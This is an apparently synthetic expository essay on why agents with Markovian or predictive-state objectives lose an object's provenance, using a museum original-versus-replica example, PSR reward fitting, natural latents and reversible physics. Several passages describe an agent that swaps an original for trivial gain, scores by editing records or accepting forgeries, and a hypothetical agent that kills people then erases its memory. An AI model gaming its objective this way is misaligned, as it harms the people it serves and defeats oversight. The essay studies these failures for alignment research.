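# Keeping an object's history in an agent's objective: history-dependent utility, non-Markovian rewards and lost provenance

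## Originals, replicas and what an agent's state records

An objective is history-dependent when the value it gives a situation depends on how the situation came about. Much of what people value works this way. Museums prize an original manuscript over an indistinguishable copy solely because of who wrote on it, who owned it and where it has been. Designers of artificial agents usually define objectives differently. They describe the world as a set of possible states, assign numbers to those states or to the transitions between them, and build the agent to seek a high total. If the states leave out the past, the objective does too. Work on the problem draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science in which agents learn from numerical rewards) and on the philosophy of value.

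Suppose an artificial agent runs a museum that displays a signed document in a case. The agent must decide once whether to "keep" the document or "swap" it for a perfect replica and destroy the original. Every sensor reading, that day and later, is the same after either action, including the camera image and the results of any chemical test of the ink. The same number of visitors come, and they go home equally pleased. But they came to see the sheet that the signer touched, so the example counts their interests as worth 1 per time step while the original is in the case and 0 while the replica is.

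Those two numbers are stipulated values of worth, and no instrument measures them. If the agent received a signal that fell from 1 to 0 after a swap, it could use that signal to tell the cases apart, and there would be no puzzle.

Some philosophers would dispute the 0. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic nature, so a perfect replica would have the same intrinsic value as the original. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) answer by separating intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. They argue that final value can depend on a thing's relation to something outside it. People may value an original work of art for its own sake because of its causal relation to the artist, and Princess Diana's dress because it belonged to her.

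Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, rejects this use of the examples. His main target is Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the pen's history gives its continued existence value as an end. Tucker replies that the pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, and that this instrumental value exists only because something else has value. Since "because of" is transitive, the pen's value derives from the value of something else, and he classes it as sentimental, not final. The reclassification changes little for a designer, since Lincoln's pen still differs in worth from an identical pen that Lincoln never used. If anything, Tucker adds to the designer's job, because he notes that the dress would have a different value had Diana been a villain. A correct valuation must therefore take account of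 her conduct as well as her ownership.

### The museum as a decision process

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard formalism, which divides the world into an agent that makes the decisions and an environment that includes everything else. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$, a description of the current situation, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier.

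For the museum, let $s_0$ be the starting state, with the original in the case and the decision still open. The action "keep" leads to state $O$ (original in the case) and "swap" leads to state $C$ (copy in the case). After that the agent can only wait, and the state stays as it is. The history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions up to now, for example $(s_0, \text{keep}, O, \text{wait}, O)$. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

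$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A constant reward of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, then, "keep" is worth 100 and "swap" is worth 0, and the agent keeps the document.

The example has worked so far because whoever wrote down $O$ and $C$ put the difference between them into the states. An agent's world model is its internal description of the world's possible states and how they change, and its ontology is the kinds of things and states that the model contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the two terms interchangeably and assumes that a programmer specifies the agent's goal over the states or objects in the ontology, so the goal can't make distinctions that the ontology lacks. An ontology that a machine has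 learned from sensor data may not contain both $O$ and $C$. The two states imply the same readings forever, so a learning method that keeps only what helps predict readings will merge them into a single state $m$, "document in the case".

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires a state to include everything in the past interaction that makes a difference for the future, and the function $p$ covers future rewards as well as future states. If the reward is to be 1 after "keep" and 0 after "swap", $m$ fails this requirement because it doesn't record which action was taken. The information is missing because the designer first fits a model to observations and only then attaches the objective to that model's states.

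### Why the agent swaps

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Start with the simplest kind, which depends on the state alone, and let the designer give the merged state any reward $c$. Both actions lead to $m$, and the agent stays there, so

$$V(\text{keep}) = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = V(\text{swap}).$$

Suppose that swapping brings a small one-off gain $\varepsilon$, such as a lower insurance bill. Then "swap" is worth $\varepsilon + c/(1-\gamma)$ and beats "keep" for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent gives up 100 units of what the visitors came for to gain 0.01 units. Raising $c$ doesn't make the agent less willing to swap. If a designer sets $c$ to 1,000 to reflect how much the document matters, the agent will spend more to stop thieves from emptying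 the case but will swap just as readily.

An obvious patch is to penalize the swap itself. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markovian reward as one that can depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on earlier history. A reward of −100 for taking "swap" in $s_0$ fits this definition and makes the agent keep the document.

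The patch covers only the agent's own choice to swap. If a cleaner makes the exchange or a borrower returns the wrong sheet, the agent never takes the action that carries the charge. A deeper problem is that the patch can't make the agent's later decisions depend on whether it swapped. Suppose a fire breaks out one step after the agent's choice, and the agent can save either the case or another exhibit worth 30. If it kept the original, the case is worth 100 and the agent should save it. If it swapped, the case is worth 0 and the agent should save the other exhibit. In the merged model both pasts lead to the same state, "document in the case, fire". Let $x$ be the total reward the agent collects from the fire onwards if it saves the case, and $y$ the total if it leaves the case. Under a Markovian reward, $x$ and $y$ are the same after either past. But the right choice requires $x > y$ after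 "keep" and $y > x$ after "swap", so no Markovian reward on these states can satisfy both, whatever the charge for swapping.

Abel and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories (as in the fire case). For each type, they show that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does. These results take the environment's states as given. If no suitable reward exists, the designer can either change the states or let the reward depend on more than the current step.

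### Rewards and utilities that take the past as input

A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on history that the current state does not record. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it first. They call a decision process with Markovian dynamics and non-Markovian rewards an NMRDP. Its reward function takes whole histories as input, and its policies have to map histories, not states, to actions. Nobody can write out the reward function case by case, because there are infinitely many histories.

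Bacchus and colleagues also describe state augmentation, which adds variables to the state to record the part of history the reward needs. In the museum, a single yes-or-no variable for "swapped" splits $m$ back into $O$ and $C$, so an ordinary Markovian reward works again, including in the case of the fire. They warn that finding a good augmentation takes considerable cleverness in general, particularly if the enlarged state space is to stay small.

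Whether a reward can distinguish the two pasts depends on how a history is defined. Bacchus and colleagues define it as a sequence of states, without the actions. In the merged model, "keep" and "swap" then both give $(s_0, m, m, \dots)$, so even a fully history-dependent reward assigns them the same value. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) defines the reward over sequences of states and actions, so the two pasts differ at the first action. If the cleaner makes the exchange out of the sensors' range, the difference disappears again, because the agent's own actions are the same as if nothing had happened.

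A utility function assigns value to whole outcomes, whereas a reward function assigns it to single steps. A utility function can be defined over states, $U(s)$, or over whole histories, $U(h)$, in which case it is called history-dependent. The blog post *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) names the agent's observations and its internal estimate of the state of the world as two possible inputs for a utility function. In the museum, both are the same after "keep" as after "swap". Writers also differ in how they use "utility" and "reward". The post *Utility versus Reward function* reserves "reward" for functions of past actions and observations and "utility" for functions of worlds, though a world in its sense includes everything the agent has observed. The post proves that the two are interchangeable when the agent knows how many steps it will take. Without such a limit, some bounded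 utility functions have no matching reward function. In the museum, a function under either name can value "keep" and "swap" differently only if its input includes the swap.

### The past fact, its traces and the agent's record

An object's provenance is its causal history: where it came from, who made or touched it, and what happened to it. Nothing anyone does later can change that history. A trace is a present physical difference left by a past event, such as ash from the burned sheet in the museum's incinerator. If the replica is perfect, there are no traces in the display case, but there may be some elsewhere. Whether the wider world always retains some is a question for physics. A record is an entry that somebody or something made about the event, in the agent's memory or in a catalogue.

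Common usage blurs these. W3C's *PROV DM*, a data model from the web's standards organisation, defines provenance as a record that describes the people, institutions, entities and activities behind a thing. That definition is sensible for databases, but in the museum it would hide the problem, because a record can be wrong or missing while the history stays the same. The Massachusetts Historical Society's catalogue entry *Pen used by Abraham Lincoln to sign the Emancipation Proclamation* records that Lincoln presented the pen to the abolitionist George Livermore through Senator Charles Sumner in January 1863, and that Colonel William R. Livermore gave it to the society in 1911. Burning the entry would not change the pen's history, and pasting it beside another pen would not make that the pen Lincoln used.

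A theft in Munich shows how the fact, the record and the evidence can differ. A technical worker at the Deutsches Museum took paintings from its depot and sold them through an auction house, as Hickley (2023) reported in *Former German museum worker sentenced to prison for stealing and selling paintings*. He replaced one of them, Franz von Stuck's *The Fairy Tale of the Frog King*, with a forged copy. He had worked there from May 2016 to April 2018 with access to the storage room, according to the broadcaster DW, in *Germany* (2023), and the court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months. An inventory entry for the Stuck would have read the same the day after the exchange as the day before, even though the original was gone. The evidence was in the forgery's paint, which anyone could have examined. The signed document is a harder case, because the copy is perfect and the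 original no longer exists.

An objective can refer to the past fact, the traces it left or the record of it, and each choice fails differently. If the objective rewards a favourable record, the agent can score well by editing the record. If it rewards the right traces, a good enough forgery also earns the reward. If it refers to the past fact, the agent can't tamper with that fact, but it can't observe it directly either and must infer it from traces and records.

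Readers' comments under *Utility versus Reward function* raise the same problem with a grimmer example. World $w_2$ is better than world $w_1$, but the agent gets from $w_1$ to $w_2$ by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. If a world that was in condition $w_2$ from the start differs from one that reached it through the killing only in the agent's memory, a utility function that ignores memory has to value the two equally. One commenter feared that the agent would make the move and then erase its memory. The reply was that erasing helps only an agent that maximises its belief about utility rather than expected utility itself. Another comment proposed that utility depend on the actual history of states and not on the agent's memory of it. This makes utility depend on the right thing, but it doesn't explain how an agent with the merged model could compute it.

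Distinguishing "keep" from "swap" therefore requires adding something to either the objective or the states it is defined over. A single yes-or-no variable was enough for one sheet in one case, with the agent watching. A real collection has many objects and many people handling them, and it is far from obvious which additions would restore the distinction there or how much memory and computation they would need. An addition that serves one value also may not serve another. It is easy to write down the condition that nobody has exchanged this sheet, but authenticity may not be reducible to any list of events that a designer could name in advance.

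## How predicting the future discards the past

The museum's learned model merged $O$ (original in the case) and $C$ (copy in the case) into one state $m$, and other learning methods can merge them too. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts how several fields independently arrived at the predictive state, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past would. Two histories lead to the same predictive state when they imply the same probabilities for all future observations.

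### Grouping histories by their futures

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, builds the summary in steps. Take every possible past and write down the probability of every future that could follow it. Put two pasts in the same group when their probabilities agree exactly. Then throw away the pasts and keep only the label of the group. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, call the groups causal states and write the rule as

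$$\overleftarrow{y} \sim \overleftarrow{y}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{Y} \mid \overleftarrow{y}) = P(\overrightarrow{Y} \mid \overleftarrow{y}'),$$

where $\overleftarrow{y}$ and $\overleftarrow{y}'$ are two pasts and $\overrightarrow{Y}$ is the future. The name can mislead. A causal state records what the past implies for the future, and it says nothing about which causes produced the present.

This rule covers a system that only emits readings. The museum agent also acts, so its future readings may depend on what it does. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the construction to processes with inputs, and *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) proves a minimality result for machines that take in actions and put out observations. Two histories now belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future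 actions. In the museum, the only later action is "wait", and any number of waits yields the same readings after "keep" as after "swap", so the two histories share a group. Each history includes the agent's own action, but this doesn't separate them because the rule compares only futures.

The merger is also permanent. Suppose that histories $h$ and $h'$ share a group and the agent then observes $o$. The probability of any further future $f$ is

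$$P(f \mid h, o) = \frac{P(o, f \mid h)}{P(o \mid h)},$$

and both numbers on the right are the same for $h'$. So the two longer histories share a group as well, and no later inspection of the model's state will pull them apart.

Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, gives a toy example of how much of the past a model can discard without predicting worse. The example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the next symbol depends only on the last two. A model that stores the last three symbols distinguishes eight histories. The oldest symbol doesn't help predict the next one, so histories that differ only in that symbol can be merged, which leaves four groups. These groups hold about 23% less information about the past than the eight histories, and exactly as much about the next symbol. A model that stores only the last symbol loses 93% of the predictive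 information.

Accurate prediction alone did not force the merger. For each of the 4,140 ways of grouping the eight histories, Huang added the prediction error to a penalty on the information stored, weighted by $\beta$. With no penalty, several groupings tied for the lowest total. For every positive weight tested up to 0.014, the four groups had the lowest total. At 0.015, the best grouping had only two groups and lost some predictive information. A model under no pressure to be compact may therefore keep a record of the swap. But the record takes up memory without improving prediction, so an ideal optimiser would remove it under even a tiny storage penalty.

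### States made of predictions

In reinforcement learning, a predictive state representation (PSR) describes the present by a list of probabilities for things that might happen next. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) defines a test $q$ as a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "wait, and the camera shows the document". Its probability $p(q \mid h)$ is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions after history $h$.

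There are infinitely many tests, but in a finite system a small core set $q_1, \dots, q_k$ is enough. The state is the vector

$$p(h) = \big(p(q_1 \mid h), \dots, p(q_k \mid h)\big),$$

and the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of its entries, with weights that do not depend on $h$. The number $k$ is the PSR's rank. Researchers generally consider PSRs easier to learn than models with hidden states, because everything in a PSR refers to something an agent can observe.

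That same feature prevents a predictive state representation (PSR) from distinguishing the original from the copy. As *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, a PSR maps two histories to the same state when they agree on the core tests. Suppose for simplicity that the museum's sensors always return the same reading, "document in case". Every test made of that reading then has probability 1, so a single test is a core set, and the state vector is $(1)$ after both "keep" and "swap".

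### Three measures of stored history

Computational mechanics also measures how much of the past a predictive model has to hold. These measures apply to stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. Statistical complexity, $C_\mu$, is the average number of bits needed to specify the current causal state. Excess entropy, $E$, is the number of bits shared by the observed past and future. Crypticity is the difference, $\chi = C_\mu - E$.

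| Process | Rule | $C_\mu$ (bits) | $E$ (bits) | $\chi$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Independent tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period-2 | 0 and 1 alternate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1s come in blocks of even length | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
| Golden mean | Never two 0s in a row | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |

The coin and period-2 values come from Barnett and Crutchfield. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) derives the values for the even and golden mean processes. Those values are given here for the case where 0 and 1 are equally likely at each free choice.

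The processes in the last two rows store the same amount of information but differ in how much of it the future reveals. In the even process, the state records whether the current block of 1s has odd or even length so far. Counting the 1s before the next 0 is enough to work this out, so the future fully reveals the state. In the golden mean process, the state records whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. But if the next symbol is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. Later symbols don't help, because the process is in the same state after any 1. One bit therefore stays unresolved two-thirds of the time, an average of 0.667 bits.

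*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) describes crypticity as information that is needed for prediction now but that the process must later erase. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) instead uses the word for a sum over both directions of time, which is 0.876 bits for an example whose forward crypticity is 0.276 bits.

None of the three measures counts history that never mattered to prediction. Ten tosses of a fair coin make ten bits of history, yet $C_\mu$, $E$ and $\chi$ are all zero. The museum swap is another example. If "keep" and "swap" were equally likely, the choice would be one bit of history, and the model would store none of it.

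A small change to the museum makes the swap cryptic. Suppose a swap leaves fresh glue on the mount, the glue has a 50% chance of setting off a humidity alarm on the first night, and nothing else sets off the alarm. To predict the alarm, the model must store the full bit for one night. The alarm rings with probability ¼, and if it does, a swap certainly took place. If it stays silent, the probability of a swap falls to ⅓, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. On average, the night's reading resolves 0.31 bits and leaves 0.69 hidden. (A single night is not a stationary process, but the arithmetic is the same.) By morning, later readings no longer depend on the swap, so the two histories merge whether or not the alarm rang.

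An objective built on such a model would pass a test run straight after the swap, then fail from the next day on for as long as the document exists. On the first night, the model's state still distinguishes a swapped document from a kept one, so a reward attached to that state gives the right answer. A day later, the state no longer distinguishes them, so the reward cannot give the right answer for both.

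### Rewards that a predictive state cannot carry

Baisero and Amato ask whether the expected reward is always a function of the state in a predictive state representation (PSR). They start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the true state. The agent gets observations and forms a belief, a probability for each hidden state given the history. The expected reward for action $a$ after history $h$ is the average of the hidden states' rewards for that action, weighted by the belief. The corresponding PSR predicts the observations as well as the POMDP does.

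The expected reward need not be a function of the PSR state and the action. Consider a POMDP with many hidden states and many actions but only one possible observation. Every test then has probability 1, so the PSR state is the number 1 after every history. Any function of that state and an action $a$, linear or not, therefore gives the same reward for $a$ at all times. But the belief can still change as the agent acts, and the expected reward can change with it. The museum is an example, with $O$ and $C$ as the hidden states and "document in case" as the only observation.

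Baisero and Amato give an exact condition for when a PSR can represent rewards as a linear function of its state. Let $U$ be the table of each core test's probability from each hidden state, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each test. Let $R$ be the table of rewards, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each action. The PSR represents the rewards accurately if and only if every column of $R$ is a weighted sum of columns of $U$. A PSR whose rank equals the number of hidden states always meets this condition. Low-rank PSRs, which researchers value for being compact, are the most likely to fail it. When the condition fails, the weights that give the closest linear fit, in the least-squares sense, are $U^{+}R$, where $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$.

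In the museum, with the single core test and the single later action "wait",

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U^{+}R = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No multiple of $(1, 1)$ equals $(1, 0)$, so the condition fails. The best fit gives both states a reward of one half. Both actions then have the same value, so any small gain from swapping is again enough to make the agent swap.

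The case study is a robot on a road of five cells. It picks up items at the left end and drops them at the right end, carrying one at a time and earning 1 for each pickup and each drop-off. It observes whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, but not whether it is loaded. There are ten hidden states, since the robot can be loaded or empty in each cell. The predictive state representation (PSR) has rank 5, because the load affects no future observation and the PSR merges the loaded and empty states for each cell. The load is in effect a fact about the past, namely which end the robot visited last. The fitted rewards pay 0.5 at either end, loaded or not, so a robot maximizing them should go to one end and stay there, although the true rewards favor shuttling back and forth.

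Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard problems, 60 of them from a well-known repository, and found that 8 fail the condition. In each of the 8, the largest error is at least half the size of the largest reward. They could solve 6 of the 8 in reasonable time with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives average returns under the true rewards.

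| Problem | Policy from true rewards | Policy from PSR rewards | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |

The damage ranges from none to a robot that does worse than chance, and it is hard to detect using the faulty model itself. Under the fitted rewards, the bad load/unload policy scores 9.1 and the correct one 2.6. In three of the six problems, the fitted rewards rank random behaviour above the correct policy. These are small textbook problems, so the share of 8 in 63 is a poor guide to how often the failure would occur elsewhere. In a task built around provenance, the failure is to be expected.

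Their repair is the reward-predictive state representation (R-PSR), which tracks expected rewards alongside predictions. An intent is a test $q$ followed by one more action $z$, and its value is

$$r(qz \mid h) = P(q \mid h)\, R(hq, z),$$

the probability of passing the test times the expected reward for $z$ afterwards. A token action that always pays 1 makes ordinary test probabilities a special case. In the museum, two intents are enough. The token action is worth 1 in any case, and "wait" is worth 1 after "keep" and 0 after "swap", so the state vector is $(1, 1)$ after one and $(1, 0)$ after the other. An R-PSR never needs more entries than there are hidden states. In all six problems, the R-PSR policies matched those from the true rewards up to sampling noise. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) places R-PSRs among the methods that must predict rewards over many steps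 as well as observations, a demand they share with bisimulation, which merges two states only if their rewards also agree.

An older fix adds the reward to what the agent observes. Baisero and Amato object that rewards are often available in training but absent in operation. This is true of the museum, where no instrument measures worth. The R-PSR avoids this problem, but someone must specify what each hidden state is worth, so the designer's model has to contain $O$ and $C$ before the construction starts. Baisero and Amato leave finding the core intents from experience alone to future work. An R-PSR also cannot detect what the agent's history leaves out. If a cleaner secretly exchanges one sheet in ten, the expected reward for "wait" is 0.9 for every sheet, and the agent cannot tell which ones to save from the fire.

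### Provenance held in independent records

So far the readings have concerned only the sheet, but museums also keep catalogues, loan papers and photographs. If the agent will consult these records, and their contents would differ after a swap, then "keep" and "swap" lead to different future observations and a predictive model distinguishes them. The model has a variable for "original or copy" because that variable helps predict the records. A later model might not contain the same variable, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which it must.

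They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between them with latent variables, quantities that the model contains but nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Two conditions give it to her:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
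- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainties $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both below some small $\epsilon$.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is one of their examples. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

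The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so anything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share passes through it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent $\Lambda$, so they share it, and Bob's latent must determine it too. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. If $\Lambda$ is a function of his latent in both cases, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so it satisfies redundancy.

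Let $\Lambda$ be "original or copy", with equal odds, and suppose each written record is right nine times in ten. A single record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. Let $X_1$ be five records in one archive and $X_2$ five in another, with all ten errors independent. Mediation then holds exactly, and either archive alone leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty. In the approximate theorem, the errors on the two redundancy conditions add up, so any rival model that explains why the archives agree must determine $\Lambda$ to within about 0.09 bits. An objective that refers to the distinction between original and copy can therefore still refer to it in the new model.

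This fails if all ten entries were copied from one clerk's note. The archives then agree perfectly, even if the clerk made a mistake. Mediation fails for $\Lambda$ because the archives still share 0.47 bits once $\Lambda$ is fixed. The wording of the clerk's note satisfies both conditions instead. A translation between models would then preserve "the catalogue calls it original", and an agent that used it to carry over its objective would protect the catalogue entry, whether or not the object was original.

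Redundancy fails when there is only one record. Let $X_1$ be the record and $X_2$ the readings from the sheet. The readings leave the full bit of uncertainty about whether the sheet is the original or a copy, and they are independent of the record, so Bob can predict both without a latent. His model contains nothing that corresponds to "original or copy", and it makes no wrong predictions. If there is no record, even Alice has no predictive reason to include the variable.

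The stability of a piece of provenance therefore depends on how many people recorded it independently, which may not match how much anyone cares about it. Many sources may record that a president signed a document, while only one diary, or none, records who held it on a given afternoon. Wentworth and Lorell also expect a natural latent between early and late states of a system when some component of the state persists. Provenance would qualify if the swap left lasting physical traces, though an agent would still need some way to read them. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find which of Bob's variables corresponds to Alice's word.

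### What trained networks discard

Causal states and PSRs describe ideal predictors. A trained network only approximates one, though some networks come close. According to *Beliefs in feedback*, Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that the activations of a small transformer trained to predict the next token contain a linear image of an ideal predictor's beliefs.

Other networks merge more histories than the ideal predictor would. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined models trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where two different boards can allow the same set of legal next moves. When applied to new tasks, the models tended to treat such boards alike, and often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Two such boards would belong to different causal states whenever they allowed different play later on. A learner trained to predict one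 step ahead may therefore lose even history that it needs for longer-range predictions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report contrary evidence in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They tested seven language models on Othello and conclude that all of them induce the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in matching internal features to the board. Both results can be right, because Yuan and Søgaard looked for the board in a model's internal features, while *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* measured which distinctions a model relies on when it learns something new. An objective attached to a model needs the distinction to be usable, so the second kind of test is closer to the museum's problem.

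A stronger objection is that transformers don't lose the past at all. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different input texts always produce different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions for this result all hold for GPT-2. If a transformer's input contains the word "swap" where it might have contained "keep", the activations differ for as long as the word stays in the input. So training on prediction does not have to erase the record. But the result covers only what was in the text, so the cleaner's unseen exchange is still lost. It also doesn't show where in the activations the difference lies or how large it is. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* says the difficulty is computing the inverse efficiently, and a designer who wanted to reward the right past would face a similar search.

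Some newer training methods are designed to produce compact states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their own next hidden state, so that each hidden state becomes a sufficient statistic of the history, one that predicts future tokens as well as the full history does. A sufficient statistic can also contain details of the past that prediction doesn't need, but any pressure to be compact works against keeping them, as Huang's toy process showed.

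Researchers also add memory back where its absence hurts prediction. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) deals with models that predict how a computer's screen will respond to an action. Identical screens can respond differently to the next click if their histories differ, so the method uses the record of past interactions to add the missing information to the state. It merges two histories when they have the same current screen and the same probabilities for what each action will do next. A file typed by its author and a later copy with identical contents and behaviour would meet both conditions, so the enlarged state would still be the same for both.

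## Whether the physical world still contains the lost history

The museum agent's model can represent "keep" and "swap" as the same state even if the physical world still differs between them. Burning the original has effects outside the display case, such as ash in the incinerator, warm air, and light that leaves through a window. According to one argument, such effects always preserve the difference between the two pasts. Provenance would then be missing only from the agent's description of the world, and an objective that seems to need the past could be defined on the exact present state instead.

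According to the argument, the history is lost through coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer variables than are needed to specify its exact physical state. Gell-Mann and Hartle (2008), in *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, give the example of gas in a box. The exact description lists the position and momentum of every particle at every moment. A coarse-grained description gives only the average energy, momentum and particle number in each of the cells into which the box is divided. In classical physics, they write, people coarse-grain because they can't collect or process all the data, but an exact description always exists in principle. "Document in the case" is an extremely coarse description of a sheet with some $10^{23}$ atoms.

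### From the present microstate back to the past

A microstate is a system's exact physical state. Take a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with anything outside it, and let the laws of motion carry its microstate $x_0$ to $x_t = \varphi^t(x_0)$ after $t$ steps. The laws are invertible if two different microstates never lead to the same one. Classical mechanics works this way. As Hartle (1997) explains in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, the present positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas are enough to compute its past as well as its future. The whole history then follows from its last entry, and any utility over histories equals some function of the present microstate:

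$$U(h) = U\big(\varphi^{-t}(x_t), \dots, \varphi^{-1}(x_t), x_t\big) = \tilde U_t(x_t).$$

The function has a subscript $t$ because it depends on how many steps it has to run backwards. The agent is part of the closed system, so the microstates that lead to "keep" and "swap" already differ before it acts.

A world of two bits can show this. The visible bit $v$ is 1 while the sensors show someone handling the sheet and 0 otherwise. The environment bit $e$ is 1 if there is ash in the incinerator and 0 if there is none. The law of this world swaps the two bits' values in one step.

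| Action | $(v, e)$ during the action | $(v, e)$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| keep | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| swap | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The visible bit ends at 0 in both cases, so a reward that depends only on $v$ cannot distinguish the two pasts. Exchanging the values again restores the earlier state, so the law is invertible. A utility that also depends on $e$ can distinguish them: $\tilde U(v, e) = 1 - e$ gives 1 after "keep" and 0 after "swap".

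Invertibility requires the second bit, because a law that set $v$ to 0 and left $e$ alone would send both pasts to $(0, 0)$. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, gives the physical counterpart, which is that merging two paths of a computation must raise the entropy of other parts of the machine or of its environment. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalls that he had already recognised in his 1961 paper that an operation that discards information can be part of a larger one-to-one operation. In the museum, if the sheet ends in exactly the same microstate after either action, the total microstate must still differ somewhere outside it.

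Suppose the agent then clears away the ash, so that $e$ exchanges values with a third bit $f$, which represents the rubbish tip and starts at 0. An objective fixed at $1 - e$ now equals 1 after both actions. The exact function $\tilde U_t$ is still correct, because it has become $1 - f$. Unlike an objective tied to one particular trace, it assigns a past swap the same value after any clean-up, because the clean-up only moves the trace and $\tilde U_t$ accounts for the move.

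### Why no agent can compute the function

The information does not stay in one place. Add $n$ random bits $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to the two-bit world, before any clean-up, and let the next step replace the ash bit by

$$e' = e \oplus r_1 \oplus \dots \oplus r_n,$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. The random bits don't change, so the law is still invertible, and $\tilde U = 1 - (e' \oplus r_1 \oplus \dots \oplus r_n)$. But an agent that lacks even one of the $n + 1$ bits learns nothing from the others about whether the swap took place. Small errors are nearly as bad. If the agent misreads each bit 1% of the time, it gets the right answer 57% of the time with 100 bits in total, and with 1,000 bits it might as well toss a coin.

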